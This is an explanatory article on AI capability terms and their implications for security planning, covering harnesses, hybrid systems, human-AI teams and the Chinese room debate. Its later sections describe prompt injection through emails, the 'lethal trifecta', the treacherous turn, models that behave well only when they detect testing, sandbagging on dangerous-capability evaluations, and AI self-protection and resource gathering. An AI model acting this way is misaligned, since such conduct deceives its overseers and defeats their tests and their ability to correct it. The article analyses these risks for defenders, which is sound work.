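# Hybrid, strong, general and super AI: what the terms mean and how they inform security planning

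## What do narrow, hybrid, strong, general and super AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess or finding a tumour in a scan. The American researchers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon named the field in 1955, when they proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The machines built since then differ widely, and writers have added the adjectives narrow, hybrid, strong, general and super to tell them apart.

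These adjectives do not come from a common scheme. A philosopher made "strong" AI famous in order to attack the idea, "general" first appeared in a paper about arms races, and the idea behind "super" goes back to a British statistician writing in 1965. The terms are not levels on a single scale, though much writing about AI treats them that way and puts today's chatbots somewhere in the middle. This is a serious mistake in security planning, because two systems placed at the same level may need quite different precautions.

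### Five terms and where they came from

Narrow AI is a system that can do one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the term. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, reproduces a magazine essay in which Kurzweil applied it to machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks". His examples were programs that route email, diagnose heart disease and land airplanes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example. Many writers call narrow AI "weak AI", even though such systems can outperform people at their tasks.

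A hybrid AI system combines different kinds of parts, such as a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers) and a symbolic program (explicit rules that people wrote), a model and its tools, or a machine and a person. Engineers were using the term by the 1990s for programs that joined neural networks to rule-based expert systems, but it has no founding paper as the other terms do. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, lists "hybrid" as one of four families of design for general systems, beside symbolic, emergentist (intelligence arises from many simple units) and universalist (the designer starts from a mathematical ideal of a learner). The term therefore describes how a system is built, not how capable it is. A chatbot that writes and runs a short program to do a sum is a hybrid.

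Strong AI has two meanings, so readers have to check which one a writer intends. The original meaning is philosophical. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name to the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Partisans of strong AI held that the program literally understood the story and that it also explained how people understand stories. Searle rejected both claims with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules to answer questions in a language he does not know. He accepted "weak" AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing theories of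 the mind. Weak AI in his sense was therefore an attitude to research, not a class of limited machines.

The second meaning is looser. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, notes that outside philosophy, people use "strong AI" more or less interchangeably with general AI, as Kurzweil did when he paired "strong" with "narrow". A program could meet either definition without meeting the other, because Searle's requires only a mind and the looser one requires only broad ability.

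General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The earliest known use of the phrase is in a paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). It described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. The systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud worried that they would remove human limits on war. People tire, make mistakes, sometimes refuse to fight, and take about twenty years to educate. Factories could copy a general machine as fast as they could make the hardware, and a war economy run on such machines would obey orders without delay or resistance.

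AI researchers seem to have missed the paper and arrived at the phrase again on their own. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it made existing systems "weak" by contrast, Deep Blue included, and because Searle had already given it another meaning. Someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use a few years later. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) has the hardcover appearing in November 2006.)

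Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. *AGI*, an undated brief from the evaluation organisation METR, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while another definition sets the threshold at 100 billion dollars of profit. Large language models (LLMs) come closest to AGI. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, but they can also do many other tasks. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it said AGI might already have arrived or be imminent, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

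Superintelligence, or super AI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, first described the idea as an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, supplied the current term, defining superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, from scientific discovery to sound judgment and dealing with others.

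There is no agreed example of a superintelligence. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and how it would be built. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) allows for a neural network, a classical program, a combination of the two, or a human brain with extra circuitry.

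### Four questions behind the five words

The two points Bostrom leaves open show why the terms don't form a ladder. A superintelligence may or may not be a hybrid, or strong in Searle's sense, because "hybrid" refers to how a system is built and "strong" to whether it has a mind. "Narrow" and "general" are two ends of a scale of generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. "Super" adds a claim about how well the system does those tasks compared with people.

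Breadth and level are easy to confuse because they tend to go together in people. Musser separates them with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, in that one could ask them nearly anything, but they were barely articulate. The table compares four kinds of system on all four questions.

| System | How is it built? | Does it have a mind? | How broad is it? | How good is it? |
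|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Hybrid: a search through possible moves, with a small neural network to judge positions | Hardly anyone thinks so | One game | Far better than any human player |
| Protein-folding model (AlphaFold) | Neural network, fed by a database search for related proteins | Hardly anyone thinks so | One family of predictions about molecules | Often close to laboratory measurement; no person can do it by eye |
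| Frontier model (OpenAI's Astra) | Neural network, usually with tools, so a hybrid in use | Disputed | Most kinds of work that a person can do at a computer | Uneven: above experts at some tasks, below ordinary people at others |
| Human-machine team (an analyst with a frontier model) | Hybrid: a person and a machine | The person does | At least as broad as the person's own work | Depends on the task and on how well the person checks the machine |

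Stockfish is narrow, hybrid and superhuman at once. It is still far from superintelligence, which requires breadth as well as a high level of ability. The frontier model's row is the hardest to fill in because the model's level varies from task to task. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Because of it, any single word for the model's level will be wrong for some tasks.

The popular account of AI nonetheless has three steps, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) sets out in their usual form. Narrow (or weak) AI does a specific task, general AI combines many tasks at around average human level, and superintelligent AI does a broad array of tasks better than people. These steps sort AI by task scope and performance together, so they combine two of the four questions and leave out the other two. The terms "hybrid" and "strong" do not appear,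 although "weak", once paired with "strong", remains as a synonym for "narrow". The paper also requires a superintelligence to improve itself autonomously. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding each step, and an operator can grant it to quite a modest program or withhold it from a very able one.

Many authors do not distinguish even the three steps. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, for example, gives "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and adds "strong AI" as a third in the next sentence. An officer who understood AGI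 in that sense, and then read a company's announcement that AGI was imminent, would prepare for something much more powerful than the company might have meant.

People also give the same systems opposite labels. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane class today's generative AI as narrow, while Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with that year's language models. They disagree mostly about what "general" means. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reserve the word for a system that can carry out any cognitive task a person can. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, considers a model general if the list of things one can ask it to do is open-ended. The second usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general", and a program that can draft a contract and then debug software does not seem narrow. But a security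 officer could not learn from either label what the model can do to a hospital's network.

### The vocabulary of security planning

Security planners use the terms asset, adversary, weakness and countermeasure. An asset is something worth protecting. For a company that has trained a large model, it is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. An adversary is anyone who would take or damage the asset on purpose, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. A weakness is a gap the adversary could use, such as an engineer's account that can copy the whole file without anyone else's approval. A countermeasure is any step that makes harm less likely or less severe. The company might require a second person to approve each copy, or cap the amount of data that can leave the building in a day. Countermeasures cost money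 and slow down honest staff, so planners try to match them to the asset's value and the adversary's capabilities.

An AI system can have any of these roles. It is an asset when someone wants to steal it, and an adversary's tool when someone uses it to write malicious code. A company that lets a chatbot read its mail has added a weakness, because a hostile message may contain instructions that the chatbot follows. The company may also use another model as a countermeasure to detect intruders. A system that worked against its own operators would itself be the adversary.

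In each case, the planner needs to know what the system can do. Stockfish plays chess better than any person, but anyone can download it for free, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing a copy. A thief would gain from stealing a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, even if it is mediocre at everything else. AISafety.info makes a similar point about control: an AI would not have to be general or superintelligent to escape human correction, since powerful hacking skills alone might make it practically impossible to shut down. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as risks of AGI, and adds that systems short of AGI could pose them to a lesser degree.

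Breadth still matters to the planner because it makes a model's possible misuses harder to list. A specialist can review the fairly short list for a protein-folding model, but nobody can write a full list in advance for a general model, so the developer has to test it for dangerous abilities. Whether the model has a mind seems to matter much less. Gubrud, who was writing about war, set consciousness aside immediately after defining AGI and asked only whether the machine could do the job.

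### Safety and security

Safety concerns unintended harm, as when a hospital's model misreads a chart and recommends the wrong dose, while security concerns intended harm, as when an intruder alters the chart so that the model gets the dose wrong. The two problems call for different reasoning. A fault that occurs once in a million uses may be tolerable for safety, but an adversary who discovers what triggers it can produce it every time.

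METR sorts the severe risks of AGI in nearly this way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from the spread of AI through society). Malicious use is a security problem, and a malfunction is ordinarily a safety problem. Loss of control is harder to classify because no person may have wanted the harm, yet developers have to restrict the access of a system that deceives its operators and monitor it closely, much as a company would with a disloyal employee. Developers who worry about this case therefore use security methods, even though they describe their work as safety.

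Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A paper on *rengong zhineng anquan* (*rengong zhineng* is "artificial intelligence") may deal with accidents, stolen data, attacks on a model or loss of control, and a translator has to choose, sometimes arbitrarily, between "AI safety" and "AI security" for the title. A reader can usually tell which is meant by checking whether the text discusses an adversary. Anyone who counts Chinese "AI safety" papers by their English titles will probably include some ordinary cybersecurity papers and will miss work on accidents that a translator labelled "security".

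## What is hybrid AI, and what does combining parts change for a defender?

The three kinds of hybrid AI combine a network with a symbolic program, a person with a machine, or a model with the software that runs it. Any of them may perform much better than anyone expected, or worse than one of its parts alone, and a defender who has tested only the parts will not know which.

### Neural networks with symbolic programs

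Neural networks cope well with messy input such as photographs and ordinary speech, but nobody can say in advance where they will go wrong. Symbolic programs follow rules that a person can read, and their mistakes are easier to trace, but somebody first has to state the problem in terms that the rules cover. Neuro-symbolic AI joins the two in the hope of getting the strengths of both. In a 2020 lecture, the American computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such systems into six types:

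1. An ordinary network that takes in symbols and puts out symbols, such as a translation program.
2. A symbolic program that calls a network for part of its work. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, searches through possible moves and uses networks to judge the positions.
3. A network and a symbolic program that divide a job between them. The network might identify the objects in a picture, and the program would then answer questions about them.
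4. A network that learns from examples that a symbolic program generated, as some networks have learned to solve integrals.
5. A network whose training includes logical rules, so that breaking a rule counts as an error.
6. A network that can call a symbolic reasoner while it works. A chatbot that uses a calculator is a simple case.

A defender mainly needs to know whether a symbolic program runs when the system produces its answer, and whether that program can reject the answer. Rules used only to train a network make some mistakes rarer, but they cannot stop a mistake the network makes later.

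AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a neural network that proposes with a symbolic program that verifies. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The symbolic program first applies its rules of geometry to the given facts and lists everything that follows. If the goal is not on the list, the network, which is a language model, proposes an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side, and the symbolic program tries again. A line from the midpoint to the opposite corner makes two smaller triangles whose sides all match, so the two angles are equal. If a proposal does not help, the language model makes another. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the full system solved 25, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. A bad proposal can waste time, but it cannot put a false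 step into the proof, because the symbolic program makes every deduction.

OpenAI divided the work in a similar way on a much harder problem in September 2026. The company reported that an internal model had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) recounts, a less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised and verified the proof. (To formalise a proof is to rewrite it in a language that a checking program can test line by line.)

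Few tasks outside mathematics and programming allow a check this strict. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives military strategy as an example of something nobody can verify the way they can verify a proof. Much security work can't be verified that way either. A program can confirm that a password meets the rules, but it has no rule for deciding whether an odd login at midnight is an intruder or an engineer working late.

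A symbolic program can still give advice where no strict check exists. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way, built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics to test computer networks for weaknesses. A language model reads the available logs and maps how an intruder could move from one weakness to the next. A symbolic program treats the map as a game between attacker and defender and computes a strategy for each, such that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The system then turns the result into plain-language advice and adds it to the language model's instructions. Over 44 tests, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, and its behaviour varied much less from run to run.

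That is a large gain, but it is not verification. The language model may ignore the advice, and the points on its maps matched those of human experts only 70 to 90% of the time. If a map leaves out a way in, the defenders can end up guarding the wrong place even when the calculation is exact.

### People with machines

In a 1990 book, the Soviet engineering psychologist Valery Venda used "hybrid intelligence" for another combination, people and computers that adapt to each other as they work. In China, Zheng Nanning and colleagues wrote of "hybrid-augmented intelligence" in 2017, and the government adopted the term in its AI development plan that year. Zheng's term covers both systems in which a person steps in when the machine's confidence is low and machines whose design imitates human cognition. A reader who meets the Chinese term should therefore check whether the system includes a person.

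*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled earlier experiments to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It narrowed 5,126 papers to 74 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Those papers, all published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons. The study expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

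| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
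| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the machines helped people, but on average the stronger of the two working alone achieved better measured results than the pair. The gain in creative tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, though the difference between creative tasks and choices is statistically significant. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

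The last two rows are probably the most useful to a security planner. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier study that gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. When sorting bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

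In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many security plans that promise human oversight rely on the same arrangement. Designers often try to improve it by showing the person the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference in these experiments. The experiments predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, human-AI teams should now do worse than the AI alone on more tasks, because AI now outperforms people on more of them.

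This does not mean that a defender should remove the person. The studies measured performance on ordinary cases, but a person who approves payments is there partly in case someone tampers with the machine. Average accuracy does not measure how often people would notice the tampering. There is some reason for pessimism, since Vaccaro and colleagues cite work showing that people often rely heavily on an AI's suggestion and look no further.

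### A model inside its harness

A language model only turns one piece of text into another. The software around it, called the harness, controls the model's input and memory, and gives it tools and a way to act. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ widely in ability.

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, meant to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The provider adapter uses the company's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories instead of losing them. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head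 Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's figures for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Model | Standard harness (cost of run) | Provider adapter (cost of run) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% ($26,100) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% ($5,500) | 98.2% ($1,500) |
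| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% ($24,200) | 100% ($4,100) |

Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than moving to the next version of the model did. With the adapter, the score also barely changed with the amount of reasoning, whereas in the standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly in the official harness, so OpenAI's engineers looked at its games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When the engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the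 model produced about a sixth as much text.

The two organisations disagreed about which number to report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores, though it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. The standard harness is reasonable for comparing models, but an attacker has no reason to choose a harness for its fairness. In every row of the table, the stronger harness was also cheaper, so a defender cannot assume that only rich attackers would use it.

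Tools can change a model's abilities further. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program to find routes. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it observed. In effect, the harness let a neural network build itself a neuro-symbolic system during the game. Astra's checking program is a weaker check than AlphaGeometry's because Astra wrote it itself and a wrong rule can predict correctly until the situation changes.

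The effect also appears in robotics. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. The same model succeeded in all 10 with new software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

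A good harness can also make up for a weaker model. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won an early round of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the team went on to win the contest with 72.56%, and all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. The winning score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard harness, though the comparison is rough because the contest may have used different games and the entrants designed their systems for this one test. Still, a company can't keep the ability out of reach just by restricting access to its best model, and nobody can withdraw a system that runs on its owner's computer.

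A capability level therefore belongs to the whole system, meaning the model, its harness and any people who work with it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue the same for autonomy, which they say does not come from swapping in a language model alone. So a security test should cover the strongest combination that an attacker is likely to assemble. Testers cannot try every combination, but a sensible minimum is the best harness the developer sells, the best published harness, common tools such as a code interpreter, and a competent person to steer. The test result also goes out of date when somebody publishes a better harness, even if the model has not changed.

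### Gains for the defender and for the attacker

A symbolic component lets a defender enforce a fixed rule. A bank could let a model draft payments while an ordinary program rejects any payment above a set limit. The wording of an email can't get the program to make an exception, because the program never reads the email. But the program protects only against what its rule covers, so an attacker might split one large payment into many small ones. An attacker might also find a bug in the program, which is one more piece of software to defend. The model must also have no way to alter the program, which rules out a checker like the one Astra wrote for itself.

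A person can refuse for reasons that nobody wrote down as a rule, and can telephone the supplier to ask whether the invoice is real. Attackers gain when the person defers to the machine, because they need to deceive only the machine. Speed makes this worse. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared a fully automated agent with human experts on security puzzles. On the puzzles that involved working out what an unfamiliar program does, the agent needed about 9 minutes in total and the people nearly five days. Nobody can review every step of work done at that pace, and a supervisor who rarely does the work may lose the skill to judge it.

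The person is probably most useful for a few decisions that are hard to undo, given enough time and a source of information other than the machine. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) recommends deciding, before delegating work to such a system, which files it may consult, whether it may send messages or make purchases by itself, and who reviews what it produces. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which parts of a task go to the machine and which to the person. Only three of their experiments had tried this, and the average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to count as evidence that it works.

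A defender can most easily limit a model at the harness, since every action passes through it. The harness can keep a log, withhold a tool or hold a message until someone approves it. But each tool also gives an attacker a possible route to the model. Hostile instructions in an email or on a web page can work because a language model receives them as the same kind of text as its owner's instructions and cannot reliably separate the two.

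Whether this does harm depends on what else the harness connects. A model that reads strangers' emails can't leak secrets it has no access to, and a stranger will find it hard to reach a model that opens confidential files but reads nothing from outside. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Each of these may pass a security review separately, and different teams may add them in different months, so the reviewer has to look at the whole set of connections whenever one of them changes. Removing any one of the three closes this route, and the ability to send information out is often the easiest to give up.

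## Does it matter for security whether an AI has a mind?

A harness limits a model in the same way whether or not the model understands what it reads. Some writers still believe a mind would change the security problem. The philosopher John Searle thought a machine without a mind could never turn on people of its own accord, and a group of Chinese engineers feared that a machine with a mind might escape control.

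### The Chinese room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when he sees certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background facts about restaurants, for example), the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

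Searle restated the argument in 2010, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is purely formal. It says what to do with symbols according to their shape (syntax), not their meaning.
2. Minds have contents with meaning (semantics). A person who thinks about a hamburger is thinking about a thing in the world.
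3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room supports the third premise. The man in it has everything a program could give a computer, so if following the rules does not make him understand Chinese, it will not make a computer understand Chinese either.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese, rather than the man. He is only one part of that system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

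A defender of the reply can say that the man's head now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. But Searle also relies on an intuition, since the man might not be able to tell what a second system in his head understands. The philosopher David Cole imagined a person whose neurons are each conscious. Those neurons might wrongly find it absurd that together they understand English.

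A security planner does not have to settle this dispute. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument sets no limit on what a program can do. It also does not rule out minds in machines, since Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers could think too. His 1980 argument was about understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not directly support his later conclusion about consciousness, because a program might understand language without having any experiences.

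### Harm without malice

Searle did draw a conclusion about security in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes the main passage in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Searle argued that people would have reason to fear a machine's malice only if it were real, and that it could not be real without consciousness. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill, but dismissed the idea that computers would set out to destroy people on their own.

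In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of argument but denies that it rules out an uprising. He argues that a computer without real desires can still contain structures that function as desires. He calls these "z-desires", after philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. For example, a chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself may come to favour placing both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer told it to, and it will move them there whether or not the desire is real. By the same reasoning, a more capable program could form a z-desire to get people out of its way.

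MIRI adds the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its trading algorithms. The loss was an accident, so it shows only that software can do great harm without malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, explains how a program could come to work against its owners. A system that pursues an objective may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value, including things people care about. If it is capable enough, it will also tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it finish its task. Neither behavior requires consciousness, so Searle's conclusion about security seems wrong even if he was right about the room.

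### Consciousness as a source of risk

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) discuss the opposite worry most fully in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Chinese title uses *qiang rengong zhineng*, literally "strong AI", where the English has AGI, and the paper combines both meanings of "strong". Liu, Zhang and colleagues contrast AGI with narrow AI, but they also say that the concept emphasises consciousness, values and a worldview, and they imagine a "machine with a soul".

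Liu and colleagues name three sources of risk. The first is that nobody can interpret the models. A diagnostic system may be right on average even though its users can't tell which factors it considered. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. For example, a European rocket failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold. The third is consciousness that people cannot control.

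This third source makes the paper a case for taking minds seriously, but Liu and colleagues mostly describe abilities under it. They expect an AGI to design its own rules of development, improve itself faster than people can follow and, once conscious, exchange information and understand the world far better. A program could do all of this without experiencing anything. Only one of their worries depends directly on consciousness, which is that the law would have to decide whether the system was a subject or property.

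They then propose to assess risk along three dimensions:

- Capability, where the critical point comes when computers can design intelligence without people.
- Motivation, meaning whether a system that surpasses people will go on obeying them. They cite Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.
- Behaviour, which they compare to the problem of an owner who hires a manager and cannot watch everything the manager does. An AGI could adapt its strategy to its situation, so good conduct in early tests would not prove that it will be reliable later.

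Consciousness comes up as a requirement only in the discussion of motivation, and the treacherous turn does not depend on it. A system with z-desires, which do not need consciousness, could cooperate for as long as cooperation served those desires and then stop.

The paper's account of the technology is out of date. Liu and colleagues treated neurocomputers, machines that imitate the electrical spikes of the brain, as a basic route to AGI, and cited scientists who expected autonomous intelligence to take several decades. They also wrote that AI generally had to learn each new task from scratch. Language models have since learned to take on new tasks from a written instruction, and they run on chips that do not imitate the brain. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, written for Google DeepMind in April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues thought that AGI could arrive "within the coming years".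 The three dimensions have aged better because they do not depend on how the machine is built.

### The countermeasures without the consciousness

Liu and colleagues propose six main countermeasures. If consciousness were a separate source of risk, some of them should be pointless for a system that isn't conscious.

They want researchers to make models interpretable by explaining networks mathematically and working out what each component contributes. This would help an operator find out whether something has distorted a system's objective, which can happen with or without consciousness. One route they suggest is to imitate human learning, partly to develop a consciousness like ours, even though they list that as a danger. Research on a non-conscious system would drop that aim but otherwise stay the same.

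Their second countermeasure is to have people write explicit rules that check each action and restrict what the system is permitted to do, since nobody can read a network's values from its source code. Such a rule works like the bank's payment limit, which applies regardless of the inner life of whatever requested the payment.

Trusted computing techniques check that a computer runs only as its owner expects. Liu and colleagues would extend them to an AGI's behaviour, with a monitor that analyses the system's actions over time and an outside mechanism that interrupts the system when its actions go wrong. A conscious system might have an interest in not being interrupted, which could be a moral objection to using the mechanism, but the mechanism would work the same way.

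They also call for common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security, none of which concerns conscious experience. These standards would make systems easier to reproduce and check.

Developers could choose an AI's motivations in advance even if it had no mind, because "motivation" here can mean whatever steers the system's choices. Häggström's z-desires are motivations in this sense. Liu and colleagues take four methods for choosing motivations from Bostrom. Developers could write down rules or goals directly, shape the system to limit its own ambitions, start from a system with acceptable motives and make it more capable, or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to do. Writing goals down is difficult because a machine that has to make people smile might do so by stimulating their facial muscles. It could make that mistake without feeling anything, because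 the fault is the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

Consciousness is hardest to ignore in the last proposal, giving an AGI human values. Liu and colleagues suggest evolutionary algorithms and learning from rewards, but they suspect that only whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, could reproduce the way people acquire values. A copy that kept a person's values might also keep their experiences. For security, though, it would be enough for the copy to make the same choices as the person.

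So the whole programme could go ahead for a system with no consciousness. The paper is useful to a defender mainly for its discussion of goals and of behaviour during testing.

### What capability tests leave out

In *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, not by the processes inside it. They reject Searle's strong AI as a basis for the definition because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They also note that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, perform well without learning as people do. Their levels therefore combine performance with generality and do not require a mind.

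This is sound advice about consciousness, but a system's inner processes also include its goals and the way it chooses between actions. Suppose two models get the same score on every test of ability, and both refuse to help with a cyberattack during testing. One refuses everywhere, while the other refuses only when it detects signs of a test. They need very different precautions despite their identical test results.

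The second model relies on an ability called situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that researchers study it purely through behaviour, for example by checking whether a model can report facts about itself or recognise an evaluation. These tests don't show whether the model has experiences, and researchers don't need to know, because an unconscious system that can tell when people are watching could still deceive them. It might also deliberately do badly in a test for dangerous abilities, in which case even the measurement of its capability would depend on its goals.

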